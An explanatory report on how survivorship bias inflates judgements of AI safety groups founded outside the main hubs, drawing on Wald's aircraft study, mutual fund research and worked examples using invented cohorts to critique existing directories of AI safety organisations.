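# Survivorship bias in judging AI safety organisations outside the main hubs

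## Which groups are being judged, and what survivorship bias is

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and teaching that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. The field is small but has grown fast, from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Most of its talent is in a few cities. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington DC as the main centres, and Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge as smaller ones.

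AI safety funders and founders want to know whether groups founded outside the main hubs succeed. They usually judge by the groups they can see. Failed groups are harder to see, so their answer tends to be too favourable. Statisticians call this error survivorship bias.

### Hubs, non-hub groups and their judges

In this report, a hub is the San Francisco Bay Area, London together with Oxford and Cambridge, or Washington DC. A non-hub group is an AI safety organisation or project founded anywhere else, and the cases of interest here come mainly from continental Europe and Asia. The line is partly a convention, and Singapore could arguably fall on either side of it. Many local groups also have "hub" in their names. The Lisbon AI Safety Hub and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, for example, are both non-hub groups, and "hub" in their names means a meeting place or shared office with a community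 around it.

AI safety groups outside the main hubs vary widely. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, at Charles University in Prague, studies systems in which many humans and AIs interact. CeSIA, in France, works on national policy. It branched off from EffiSciences, an association started by students of the country's four écoles normales supérieures. AI Safety Collab is a training programme. Its central team handles applications and infrastructure for an introductory course, which local groups in Europe and beyond run in their own communities, according to its call for organisers, *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter Local Organizer Sign-Ups Open*. The Lisbon AI Safety Hub is a local community whose founder wanted to fill a gap in AI safety in Portugal. Some groups are less developed, such as the AI safety community in Jakarta, which consists of a WhatsApp group.

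The most influential judge is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Its capacity-building team, which funds training, communities and infrastructure, has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025 across all locations, including the hubs, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Eleven people cannot know every small group in Europe and Asia at first hand, and private donors know fewer. Founders choosing a city are judges too. Those in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and from which much of the AI safety community came, have long compared locations in public. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* ranks criteria such as local culture and the presence of like-minded people, and was written partly because earlier discussions had left out Asia and mainland Europe.

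### The claim that building outside the hubs works

The clearest recent statement of the claim is *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* (CalEA, 2026), by a forum user who founded the Lisbon group. It proposes sending experienced founders to cities with no AI safety community. Each would arrive with a budget and a playbook, work for three to six months beside a local person who owns the project from the start, then move on and advise remotely. One founder could start three or four groups a year. CalEA writes that "there is already a proven model of success" and offers as proof two groups, in Singapore and Lisbon, that people from elsewhere founded with local partners.

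Both groups exist, but CalEA does not say how many similar attempts failed. The proposal does include a weaker case, Japan, whose AI safety community CalEA says has not turned into a continuous and meaningful hub. Japan appears in the passage on places that could use help, but not in the argument that the model works.

Marius Wenk, in *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, argues for a European network that grows from city groups to national organisations and then to an international body. His cases include AI Safety Bulgaria, which a few volunteers started in 2024 with national courses and which was building an in-person network in Sofia by mid-2025; Effective Altruism Switzerland, which grew out of a Geneva group; and CeSIA. All three were running when he wrote. He favours starting small partly because a local group is an easy way to test an idea. If nobody comes,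 the founder has picked the wrong city, has a bad idea or is doing something wrong. To use that test, a reader would need to know how often groups fail it, but the essay describes none that did.

Some arguments for AI safety groups outside the main hubs don't rely on examples of successful groups. *There should be more AI safety hubs* argues that mid-career professionals and would-be founders often cannot move, and that a field concentrated in a few cities is prone to groupthink. It also gives reasons against new hubs. They need valuable people to found them, they cost money, a shared office is hard to open before there is anyone to use it, and concentration may be so useful that drawing people away from the existing hubs does net harm. Survivorship bias doesn't affect any of these arguments, but they don't show how often new groups succeed, and people usually rely on well-known examples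 for that.

"Succeeds" can mean at least four things: a group still exists; it produces output such as papers, courses or events; it influences laws, companies or public debate; or it trains people who go on to work in the field. CalEA's targets combine several of these. It aims for at least four new groups in a year that can function independently, fellowships with ten or more graduates, events with ten or more regular attendees, and at least five people from each city accepted into further fellowships or AI safety jobs. The targets don't include influence, although the proposal's case for putting a group in every EU member state relies heavily on influence through members of the European Parliament and the reach of EU law.

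How much survivorship bias can distort a judgement depends on how success is measured. If the measure is survival and the judge looks only at groups that still exist, the success rate is 100 per cent whatever happened to the rest. If the measure is people trained, a list of existing groups leaves out successes such as a group that taught thirty people and then closed.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing a conclusion about a whole group from only the members that survived some selection, when survival is related to the quality being studied. If survival were unrelated to that quality, the survivors would be a fair sample of the group.

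The standard example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War, when Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage on those that came back. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of his wartime memoranda, includes a hypothetical mission on which 400 planes leave and 359 return. Engines make up 27 per cent of the planes' area but take only 19 per cent of the hits found on returning planes, because planes hit there tend not to return. Wald estimates that one engine hit downs a plane with probability 0.39, and one fuselage hit with probability 0.05. Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that the memoranda contain no advice to armour the undamaged parts, although popular versions of the story say Wald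 gave it. His colleague W. Allen Wallis did recall in 1980 that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) traces the familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, who made it around 2005.

Two features of Wald's method also apply to organisations. It requires the number of planes that set out, and it requires information beyond the damage on the planes that returned. If every hit on the returning planes is in one area, either the enemy never hit the other area or every plane hit there went down. Wald used outside information about how gunfire spreads over a plane to distinguish these cases. Similarly, an assessor who finds ten surviving AI safety groups in a region may not be able to tell from those groups whether founders started twelve or sixty. The air force knew how many planes had taken off, but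 nobody has to register the founding of an AI safety group, and many begin as a reading circle or a chat.

Survivorship bias arises in assessments of non-hub groups because they include a group only if it still exists or somebody remembers it. The few defunct groups that people remember are most likely those that were large or had well-connected founders. A reading group that met for one winter at a provincial university will probably be left out.

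The founding cohort is all the groups started in a given place and period, whatever became of them. The sampling frame is the list from which an assessor draws the groups to study, such as a directory, a map or a funder's records. The survivors-only rate is the share of successes among groups that still exist, and the full-cohort rate is the share among all groups in the founding cohort. For example, if founders start 20 groups, 8 still exist, and 6 of those 8 meet the standard for success, the survivors-only rate is 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent. If none of the other 12 ever met the standard, the full-cohort rate is 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent.

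Which groups a source includes matters even to someone who isn't calculating a rate. CalEA used the AISafety.com map of communities to look for places without a group, and lists Cyprus, Estonia, Greece, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta and Romania as the EU members that lack one. A map of current groups doesn't distinguish a country where nobody has tried to start one from a country where a group opened, found no audience and closed. A founder planning to move to Bucharest would want to know which is true of Romania.

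### Overstated results and borrowed credit

Two other errors also make non-hub groups look better than they are, and they need different remedies.

Groups may overstate their own results. CalEA reports considerable local interest once the Lisbon group existed. That may well be right, but the claim comes from the founder and no attendance figures support it. This error is separate from survivorship bias because it concerns the information about a group already in the sample. An assessor who tracked down every closed group in Europe would still make it by taking each founder's word. Auditing the attendance records of every surviving group would remove it but leave the survivorship bias unchanged.

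Assessors may also credit a group with what would have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours openly adjusts for this when it discusses BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. The guide assumes that the courses made each of them about 10 per cent more likely to join, which comes to nearly 100 careers. The 10 per cent could be well off in either direction, but it is right to make such an adjustment. Nobody has made one for Lisbon. CalEA says that the interested people in Portugal were already there and only needed somewhere to go, but some of them might have found an online course or a group abroad. A commenter on the proposal raised the same doubt about the travelling founders, arguing that existing support services for new groups could do the job if they had more capacity.

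One number can contain all three errors. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60 per cent named a specific training or community project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. They could not know what career they would have had without the project. The survey also covered only people who had stayed in the field, not those who took a course, lost interest and went back to other work. 80,000 Hours concedes in another passage that people who do not get involved are hard to survey. The figure is decent evidence that such projects mattered to those who stayed, but it does not show what share of participants stayed or separate hub from non-hub projects.

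### How a failure drops out of view

A failed group can go missing because it closed. CalEA says the likely causes are a lack of local interest, a group petering out, or a capable local leader taking a job elsewhere or moving to London or San Francisco. It says other groups have found successors, but a group that finds none may have no closing date, only a last event. 80,000 Hours similarly says that university groups fall apart easily without strong organisers. CalEA would consider the programme worthwhile "even if only half survive", which is a reasonable bar, but the two surviving examples give no information about whether new groups meet it.

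A group can also drop out by pivoting, which means it keeps its name, its staff and perhaps its grants but works on something else, such as general technology ethics or commercial AI training. An assessor who checks only whether the organisation still exists will count it as a survivor, and one who searches only for AI safety groups will miss it. Neither will record that an attempt to build AI safety capacity in that place ended. CalEA's list of the proposal's main risks includes a version of this, in which a new group drifts from its original aims once it loses contact with the core of the field.

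A group can also disappear from the record because nobody wrote about it. A post-mortem, a published account of why a project ended and what its founders learned, can keep a closed group on the record long after its website has gone. Writing one takes time from people who have usually moved on to other work, and it brings in no money. Without one, an outsider may find only a passing mention. A reader of CalEA's remark about Japan, for example, learns that a community there has struggled, but not which groups people started, when they started them, or what went wrong.

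## How much a survivors-only count overstates success

Leaving out closed groups can overstate success by a little or a lot, depending on how many groups closed and how much worse they did than the survivors.

### The formula

A founding cohort consists of groups that still exist and groups that have closed. Let s be the share of the cohort that survives, q the success rate among survivors (the survivors-only rate), and d the success rate among closed groups, counting whatever they achieved before closing.

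Survivors make up a share s of the cohort and succeed at rate q, so they add s·q to the cohort's success rate. Closed groups make up the remaining 1 − s and add (1 − s)·d. Together:

full-cohort rate = s·q + (1 − s)·d

Subtracting this from the survivors-only rate gives the error:

overstatement = q − s·q − (1 − s)·d = (1 − s)·(q − d)

Here 1 − s is the share of the cohort that the assessor cannot see, and q − d is the gap in success rate between the visible groups and the missing ones. The formula multiplies the two, so a cohort that lost 80 per cent of its groups with a gap of 10 percentage points has the same error, 8 points, as one that lost 20 per cent with a gap of 40.

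The survivors-only rate overstates success most when no closed group succeeded. Then d is zero, the full-cohort rate is s·q, and the survivors-only rate is too high by a factor of 1/s. If half of the groups started by CalEA's travelling founders survived, for example, the survivors' success rate could be at most double the rate for the whole programme.

A directory of current groups is enough to work out q, but not s or d.

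### Forty invented groups

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic and are not an estimate for Europe or Asia. Founders start 40 groups outside the hubs. A group succeeds if it helps at least five people into AI safety jobs or further fellowships, which is one of CalEA's targets. Today 16 of the groups still exist, and 8 of those have met the target. Of the 24 that closed, 2 met it before closing.

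Here s is 16/40, or 40 per cent, q is 8/16, or 50 per cent, and d is 2/24, or about 8 per cent. The full-cohort rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent, which is 25 points below q. The formula gives the same difference, since 0.6 × 41.7 points is 25 points. An assessor who looks only at the survivors reports twice the true rate. One who knows about the 24 closures but assumes they all failed reports a rate 5 points too low, since 8 successes out of 40 is 20 per cent.

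Suppose funders spent $600,000 on each survivor and $150,000 on each closed group, because most closed groups stopped early. The 16 survivors cost $9.6 million and produced 8 successes, or $1.2 million per success. The 24 closed groups cost $3.6 million and produced 2 successes, so the whole cohort cost $13.2 million for 10 successes, or $1.32 million each. Including the closed groups halves the success rate but raises the cost per success by only 10 per cent.

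The two measures move so differently because closed groups are 60 per cent of the cohort by number and only 27 per cent by spending. Other assumptions give other results:

- If closed groups had cost as much as survivors, the cost per success would be $2.4 million, double the survivors-only figure.
- If no closed group had succeeded, it would be $1.65 million.
- If four closed groups had succeeded instead of two, it would be $1.1 million. The survivors-only count would then make success look more expensive than it was, while still overstating the success rate (50 per cent against 30).

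Someone deciding whether to leave a job to found a group should care most about the success rate, since one person can found only one group at a time. A funder who could support all 40 should care more about cost per success, but that figure depends on counting all the costs. If the survivors' founders drew salaries from their grants while each closed group also used unpaid work worth $100,000, the cost per success would be $1.56 million. A failed group can also lose a lot of money, for example by signing a long office lease before it has an audience.

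### When the error is small or runs the other way

The following cohorts, also invented, all have 40 groups and a survivors-only rate of 50 per cent.

| Cohort | Survivors (successful) | Closed (successful) | Full-cohort rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 16 (8) | 24 (2) | 25% | 25 points |
| Few closures | 36 (18) | 4 (0) | 45% | 5 points |
| Closed groups did as well | 16 (8) | 24 (12) | 50% | 0 points |
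| Most closed groups finished their job | 16 (8) | 24 (18) | 65% | −15 points |

Few closures are likely in a young cohort, because groups founded last year have had little time to fail. They have also had little time to succeed, so a survivors-only count is of little use even though its error is small. Closures can also be rare because a group costs almost nothing to run. A WhatsApp community like the one in Jakarta can exist for years without anyone deciding to end it, so a survivors-only count of such groups still includes the failures.

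Closed groups may have done as well as surviving ones if they closed for reasons unrelated to their work. For example, a group that was doing better than its neighbours may close because its capable organiser takes a job in London.

A survivors-only count can understate success when successful projects tend to be short. A team might translate a textbook, run a course for one winter, or campaign on a bill until parliament votes, and then stop as planned. Enough successes like these push d above q. *The Impact of Learning From Failure on New Ventures’ Sustainable Development* reports that academics criticise equating start-up failure with closure, because it counts founders who chose to shut their company as failures. The paper instead defines failure as falling short of the venture's expected goals, and by that standard a project that finishes its job and stops has succeeded. Understatement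 is probably uncommon among groups that set out to build a lasting community, as the Lisbon founder did, and more common among projects with a fixed end.

### Why risky methods look better among survivors

Leaving out failures also distorts which methods seem to work. Organisations learn by watching other organisations, and the ones they can watch are mostly survivors. Denrell (2003) argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that a risky practice can therefore seem to improve performance even if it is unrelated to performance in the full population.

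In another invented cohort, twenty cautious founders hold monthly meetings in a borrowed room, and each of their groups scores 50 out of 100 for usefulness. Twenty bold founders hire staff and rent an office before they have an audience. Half of their groups score 90 and half score 10, so the bold groups also average 50. Every group that scores below 30 then closes, which leaves twenty cautious groups at 50 and ten bold ones at 90. A visitor who sees only these groups concludes that renting an office early adds 40 points. The visitor would conclude the same if only a quarter of the bold groups had scored 90, although the bold average would then be 30, well below the cautious one.

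Denrell argues that, by the same reasoning, putting all of an organisation's resources into one thing will look better than spreading them, and unreliable practices will look better than reliable ones. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how Denrell came to the idea. A seminar speaker had praised people who start several companies for their persistence and their ability to win over sceptics. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would take the same qualities, since a bad idea costs more when its founder won't give up and persuades others to pay for it.

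CalEA's case for travelling founders may be affected by survivorship bias. The Singapore and Lisbon groups may well have lasted because they paired an outside founder with a local partner, but groups that closed may have had the same arrangement.

The argument holds only if poor performance leads to closure and the method widens the spread of results, which may not always be the case. It is also not an argument against taking risks. Some funders practise hits-based giving, which means backing many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. These funders need to know the average result of all the bold groups they might back, and they can't work that out from the survivors alone.

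Judging only the oldest groups doesn't solve the problem either. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill and some luck. In every period, the worst-performing tenth closed and new firms replaced them. When luck changed from period to period, the share of highly skilled firms rose steadily. When each firm's luck was drawn once at the start, from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards one half. The firms that lasted longest owed their survival mainly to extreme luck. A local group that found a generous, loyal donor in its first month has this lasting kind of luck.

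Adding a few well-known failures to a survivors-only count may not be enough to correct it. Most studies of fads cover things that became popular and then faded, but leave out everything that never caught on. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (Denrell and Kovács, 2015) uses simulations and the *New York Times* archive to show that this omission biases estimates of what drives popularity. A sample of AI safety groups that added only the best-remembered closures would have the same fault.

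Knowing that a sample is biased doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants successful firms whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out, then asked them to bet on a new firm. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased but still drew wrong conclusions from them, according to a summary by CSSLab (2022), a co-author's research group.

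### What mutual fund records show

The best measurements of survivorship bias come from studies of mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares. Fund companies often close funds that do badly or merge them into others. Researchers can usually recover a defunct fund's past returns, so they can compare the full original group with the survivors. They measure performance by alpha, the yearly return above or below what a fund's exposure to market risks would predict.

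Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed all the funds that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged. They restated the results in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001). Of 188 larger funds, 42 had merged by the end of 1993. Survivors had an average alpha of −0.13 per cent a year, compared with −2.88 per cent for the funds that disappeared. The formula also works for averages, and here it gives 0.22 × 2.75, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. Their own estimate was higher, at 0.91 points, though it varies with the time horizon and the model. The average fund's alpha is about −0.7 per cent, so an error of this size can make funds that lag the market appear to beat it.

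Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, used a larger set of 2,071 funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 1,346 were still operating at the end. Survivors beat funds with the same objective by 0.10 per cent a month, and dead funds trailed by 0.26 per cent. With 35 per cent of the funds gone, the formula gives 0.35 × 0.36, or 0.13 points a month, which matches the overstatement in the paper. A dead fund's performance depended heavily on why it disappeared. Liquidated funds trailed their peers by 0.45 per cent a month, and merged funds by 0.19 per cent. The 36 funds that left the data for unknown reasons or because the database's manager dropped them did slightly better than their peers.

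They also found that the bias grows with the length of the sample, from 0.07 points a year in one-year samples to 0.37 in five-year samples and about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. They attribute this to companies judging a fund on several years of returns. Each year's return therefore counts in several successive decisions about whether to close the fund, and the most recent returns have not yet counted in all of them.

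Other estimates for funds vary widely. Carhart (1997), in an earlier paper also called *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, cites 1.4 points a year from Malkiel and 0.8 from Brown and Goetzmann. More recently, *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, from the fund company Dimensional, finds that looking only at survivors raises the median alpha by 0.60 points a year for 1991 to 2020. It also reports the share of funds with an alpha reliably above zero, which is close to a success rate. That share was 4.5 per cent among survivors and 2.4 per cent among all funds, and the latter is below the 3.2 per cent that Dimensional would expect from chance.

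Researchers disagree more about whether survivorship creates false patterns of success. Brown and colleagues described a mechanism much like Denrell's a decade before him, in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992). If all funds have the same average return but some are more volatile, and the worst performers close each year, the volatile funds that remain have higher returns than the steady ones, so past winners seem to keep winning. Their numerical examples suggest that this effect could be strong enough to explain the evidence that past returns predict future ones. Carpenter and Lynch disagreed in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence* (1999). In their simulations, the false pattern was never as large as the one reported in studies of the time, and when funds closed after several bad years instead of one, survivorship tended to make past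 winners look like future losers. Carhart and colleagues found support for Carpenter and Lynch in real fund data, where evidence of lasting success was weaker among survivors than in the full sample.

Including closed funds creates a smaller problem. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, points out that funds close after poor returns, which are partly bad luck. A closed fund has no later years to offset that luck, so its manager looks less skilled than they were. Linnainmaa's draft put the effect at roughly 0.8 points a year. The published version, summarised in Larocco (2013), *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)*, has smaller estimates. The effect distorts judgements of managers' skill but not of what investors earned. Similarly, the full-cohort rate correctly describes what became of the groups that founders started, but a group that closed because its only organiser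 fell ill is weak evidence about the city or the founder.

These sizes can't be applied to AI safety groups or to charities in general. A percentage point of yearly return doesn't convert into a share of successful groups, and both the closure rate and the gap between survivors and closed groups could be very different. Only 3.6 per cent of funds disappeared each year in the 1962–1995 data, which would remove about 17 per cent of a cohort in five years. If small volunteer groups closed at 20 per cent a year, an invented but plausible rate, two thirds would be gone in the same time. The gap is even harder to guess. Funds that disappeared trailed survivors by about 4 points a year, which is small compared with the difference between a group that trains dozens of researchers and one that trains nobody. Funds also close mainly because of poor returns, whereas a charity may close because a grant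 ended, its founder left or its work was done.

Charities also have nothing like a fund's monthly returns, and even fund records have gaps. Elton and colleagues examined a database sold as free of survivorship bias. It had no monthly returns for 51 of the small funds they checked, 50 of which had merged or been liquidated. Carhart and colleagues could find no returns at all for 53 dead funds, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source, so they warn that their estimates of the bias are probably too low.

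## Why lists and maps of AI safety groups miss the ones that closed

Researchers can measure survivorship bias in mutual funds because fund databases keep records of most dead funds. Nobody keeps a similar register of AI safety groups, so an assessor has to start from lists made for other reasons, such as estimating the size of the field or pointing newcomers to organisations they could join.

Several of these lists were compiled in hindsight. Suppose two groups started in 2018 and one of them stopped in 2020. The compiler finds the surviving group's website, sees that it started in 2018 and adds a row. The other group gets a row only if the compiler remembers it or happens to find a trace of it. The finished list therefore mostly shows the groups from 2018 that still exist, although it appears to include every group that started that year.

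### A count of the field in 2025

The most detailed of these lists is in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates how many people work on AI safety. McAleese found organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites. He also had data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley. One table covers technical research and gives each organisation's founding year, any closure year, and estimated staff in full-time equivalents. Another covers governance, advocacy and other non-technical work.

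McAleese's method suits his purpose of measuring the field's growth, but it is a poor way to find closed groups. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. A disbanded group offers little of that, and one that stopped years ago may no longer have a website. Counting full-time equivalents also leaves out the smallest groups. A reading circle that volunteers run in the evenings has almost no full-time staff, so it has no obvious place in the table, whether or not it is still active.

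Only three technical organisations are listed with a closure year, 2024 in each case: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, one of the field's oldest organisations; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford; and Sam Bowman's Alignment Research Group at New York University. None is in continental Europe or Asia. The table of 45 non-technical organisations has no closure column, so CeSIA, the French nonprofit SaferAI and the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI could appear there only as active groups. Anyone using these tables to judge continental European and Asian groups would find no closures among them.

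Some of the errors are easy to see. Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, had two rows in the first version of the technical table, one with 10 staff and one with 40. After a reader noticed, McAleese replaced them with a single row of 30. The totals line still gives 70 organisations and 645 staff, but the 69 remaining rows add up to 629. MIRI has a closure year of 2024 in the technical table and a founding year of 2024 in the non-technical one, because it stopped most of its technical research and turned to policy and public outreach. Anyone who merges the two tables without checking will count MIRI as both a closure and a new organisation, although it only changed its work.

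The table's mistake about a Prague group matters more for judging non-hub groups. It dates the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group to 2023, but McAleese's own list from September 2022 already includes it, with two researchers. An assessor who used these dates to sort groups by founding cohort would put it in the wrong cohort.

A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the technical table left out many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organisations as he could and asked for names. The revised table has one technical group that is clearly in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. The missing Chinese groups still exist, so this gap is separate from survivorship bias, but it could also skew an assessment in either direction. If a compiler who searches in English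 finds only the Chinese groups with strong international ties, the list will overstate how well Chinese groups do on measures such as foreign fellowships, and it may leave out groups with more influence at home.

### The closure rate the table implies

The technical groups operated for a combined 277 years, counting each from its founding to its closure, or to 2025 if it was still open. Three closed, a rate of 1.1 per cent a year. At that rate, a cohort would lose about 5 per cent of its groups in five years.

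This closure rate is hard to believe. Mutual funds disappeared about three times as fast, even though a fund has a company behind it and earns fees from its investors. Many AI safety groups have only a few staff and depend on one or two grants. The technical table also includes organisations that date back to 2000 but has no closures before 2024, so either no technical AI safety group closed in more than two decades or the table is missing the ones that did.

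*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) named 21 technical groups that were active at the time. Because the list was written before their outcomes were known, the groups can be followed forward to see which ones closed. According to the 2025 table, 17 were still active and three had closed. The remaining group, a two-person company called Encultured AI, is missing from the table without explanation. It may have closed or moved to other work, or McAleese may have forgotten it.

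| Calculation | Groups lost | Base | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years in the 2025 table | 3 | 277 group-years | 1.1% |
| 2024 only, from the 2025 table | 3 | 49 groups | 6.1% |
| The 2022 list followed to 2025 | 4 | 21 groups over three years | 6.8% |

If Encultured AI still does AI safety research, the loss in the last row falls to about 5 per cent a year. Either figure is several times the rate from the whole 2025 table. The whole-table rate is lower because it spreads the same closures over all the years that the surviving groups have existed, including many years for which nobody recorded the groups that failed.

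At a closure rate of 6.8 per cent a year, a cohort loses about 30 per cent of its groups in five years. If survivors succeeded 40 percentage points more often than closed groups, a figure made up for illustration, counting only survivors would overstate the success rate by 12 points, or by 2 points if the closure rate were 1.1 per cent a year. A sample of 21 groups, most of them well known and in the hubs, can't be used to estimate the closure rate for small groups in Europe or Asia. The list had only two groups in continental Europe, the Prague research group and the company GoodAI, also in Prague, and both are listed as active in 2025.

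### What filling in backwards does

Comparing the two lists also shows the hindsight effect. McAleese's 2025 table includes 20 technical groups that, by its own dates, existed by the end of 2022 but were missing from his 2022 list. All 20 were still active in 2025, compared with 17 of the 21 groups on his 2022 list.

The older groups were probably no less stable than the newcomers. McAleese could add a group in 2025 only if it still existed or had left enough traces for him to find it. The 2025 table has 49 technical rows with no counterpart in the 2022 list. They include dozens of groups he had missed, and none has a closure year. The three closures in the table are all of groups he already knew about.

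The same effect makes growth look steeper than it was. Each new search adds surviving groups to the counts for past years, but not groups that closed before the search. In 2022 McAleese counted about 20 technical organisations and expected 40 by 2029, but his 2025 table shows 39 already existing in 2022. A reader who noticed that his figures for past years had risen suggested that the current count of researchers could be 50 to 100 per cent too low, because compilers tend to notice people years after they start. McAleese agreed that the longer list of organisations had raised his estimates, and added that his model had also changed. The old model assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. The new one assigns each organisation its present size in every year since it started, so Google DeepMind's safety staff count as 30 people in 2010.

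That shortcut is another kind of hindsight, since it counts a group in its early years at the size it reached only because it survived. This simplification is tolerable for a growth chart, and McAleese conceded that the early figures were too high. But it would badly mislead someone judging how quickly a new group in Warsaw should be able to hire.

### A history that borrowed the same list

A dataset on the history of AI safety, published in July 2026, records closures as events. It contains 323 events, each with a primary source, involving 129 actors between 2005 and June 2026, and covers grants and publications as well as organisations. Eleven of the events are changes of focus and three are closures, and together they concern only ten organisations.

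The closures listed are all well known. The FTX Future Fund, a large donor, collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in 2024, as did OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had promised to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Of the three, only FHI was a research organisation in its own right. An assessor looking for a local group that ran out of money or volunteers would find none.

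Both lists show few closures, but they are not fully independent evidence that closures are rare. The dataset includes newly founded organisations taken from McAleese's analysis, so a group missing from McAleese's tables had one fewer way into the dataset. The lists also disagree about which groups closed. FHI is the only closure in both, because the dataset treats MIRI's change in 2024 as a pivot and records no closure for the New York University group.

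The author warns that the number of events reflects how much material was collected and is a poor guide to how much happened. Coverage of recent years came from live primary sources and is much more detailed than coverage of 2005 to 2015, which relied on retrospectives. Those retrospectives are unlikely to mention small groups.

That warning also applies to the dataset's founding counts. It lists a record 24 organisations founded in 2024 and 7 founded in 2025. McAleese finished his list in September 2025, which probably explains part of the drop. The 2024 record may also be partly due to timing, because groups founded that year had existed long enough for McAleese to find them but had had little time to close, whereas many small groups founded in, say, 2019 could have closed and dropped out of sight before he compiled the list.

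### The AISafety.com map and its graveyard

A newcomer is more likely to use the map on AISafety.com, a volunteer-supported site that gathers resources for the AI safety community. The organisation Nonlinear paid a one-off bounty for the original 2023 map, whose maker knew of no plans to fund its upkeep. *Map of AI Safety v2* announced a replacement that sorted projects into 16 categories, from governance to podcasts, and added a "graveyard" for discontinued projects.

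A graveyard of discontinued projects is an improvement on most directories, which delete an entry when a project ends. But unless someone goes back and adds older projects, it will hold only those that were on the map before they ended. A group that opened in Vienna in 2019 and closed in 2021, before the first map appeared, would be missing, as would any group that closed without anyone submitting it. The announcement does not include the number of discontinued projects or a breakdown by region, so it does not show how many closed in Europe or Asia.

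On 25 March 2026 the map had a little over 300 current entries. Going by their descriptions, about 20 are based in continental Europe or Asia or work mainly on those regions. They include the Prague research group, CeSIA, a shared office in Zurich called PEAKS, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, and WhiteBox Research, which trains researchers in the Philippines. Some of the 20, such as the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and a Swiss venture capital firm, are not AI safety groups in any ordinary sense. The entries have a description and a category but no founding year, so an assessor can't sort them into cohorts without further research.

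Of CalEA's two examples of success, the Singapore group is on the main map and the Lisbon group isn't. This is probably because AISafety.com keeps a separate directory of local communities, which CalEA used to look for countries without a group. An assessor who treated absence from the main map as a sign of closure would wrongly count the Lisbon group as closed.

The current entries also include groups that may have ended. The map describes the New York University group in the present tense, although McAleese says it closed in 2024. The map's blog entries give more information about activity, such as when the author last posted. An assessor who counts a closed group as a survivor overstates the survival rate. If the assessor then finds no recent work from the group, the success rate among supposed survivors falls, which can hide part of the survivorship bias in that figure.

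Bryce Robertson, who maintains AISafety.com, acknowledges that lists of courses, funders and local groups tend to go out of date, and that until recently the site's upkeep was "largely ad hoc", with the team making changes as it heard of them. That probably favours openings, because founders want people to know about a new group and have little reason to report that an old one has become inactive. Robertson has since scheduled a general sweep of most of the site's lists every three months and, for some of them, a request every six months asking the owners of active projects for an update. Recording which owners don't reply would help the team spot dormant projects, although an organiser who doesn't reply may only have changed email address.

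### Lists that keep old names, and lists with a date

A list that is added to over the years without removing old names keeps more of the failures. Rice has tracked people and organisations in the field in *AI Watch* since October 2017. The database shows 155 organisations, including Road to AI Safety Excellence, a 2017 project to build a course for future researchers, and the General AI Challenge, a contest with links to GoodAI. Neither appears in McAleese's tables or among the AISafety.com map's current entries. Rice also names the people who worked at each organisation, so an assessor knows whom to ask.

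AI Watch doesn't show when organisations closed. Its dates for people don't help much, because 6,172 of its 9,061 positions have no end date, and a blank can mean that the person is still there or that nobody checked. Many of its 155 organisations are universities, some with a single person attached, so the total isn't a count of AI safety groups. The site was last updated in June 2024. By then its funder was paying mainly for updates to organisations already in the database, with some new groups from the effective altruism movement. The AISafety.com map still presents AI Watch as a working database, despite the lack of updates since then.

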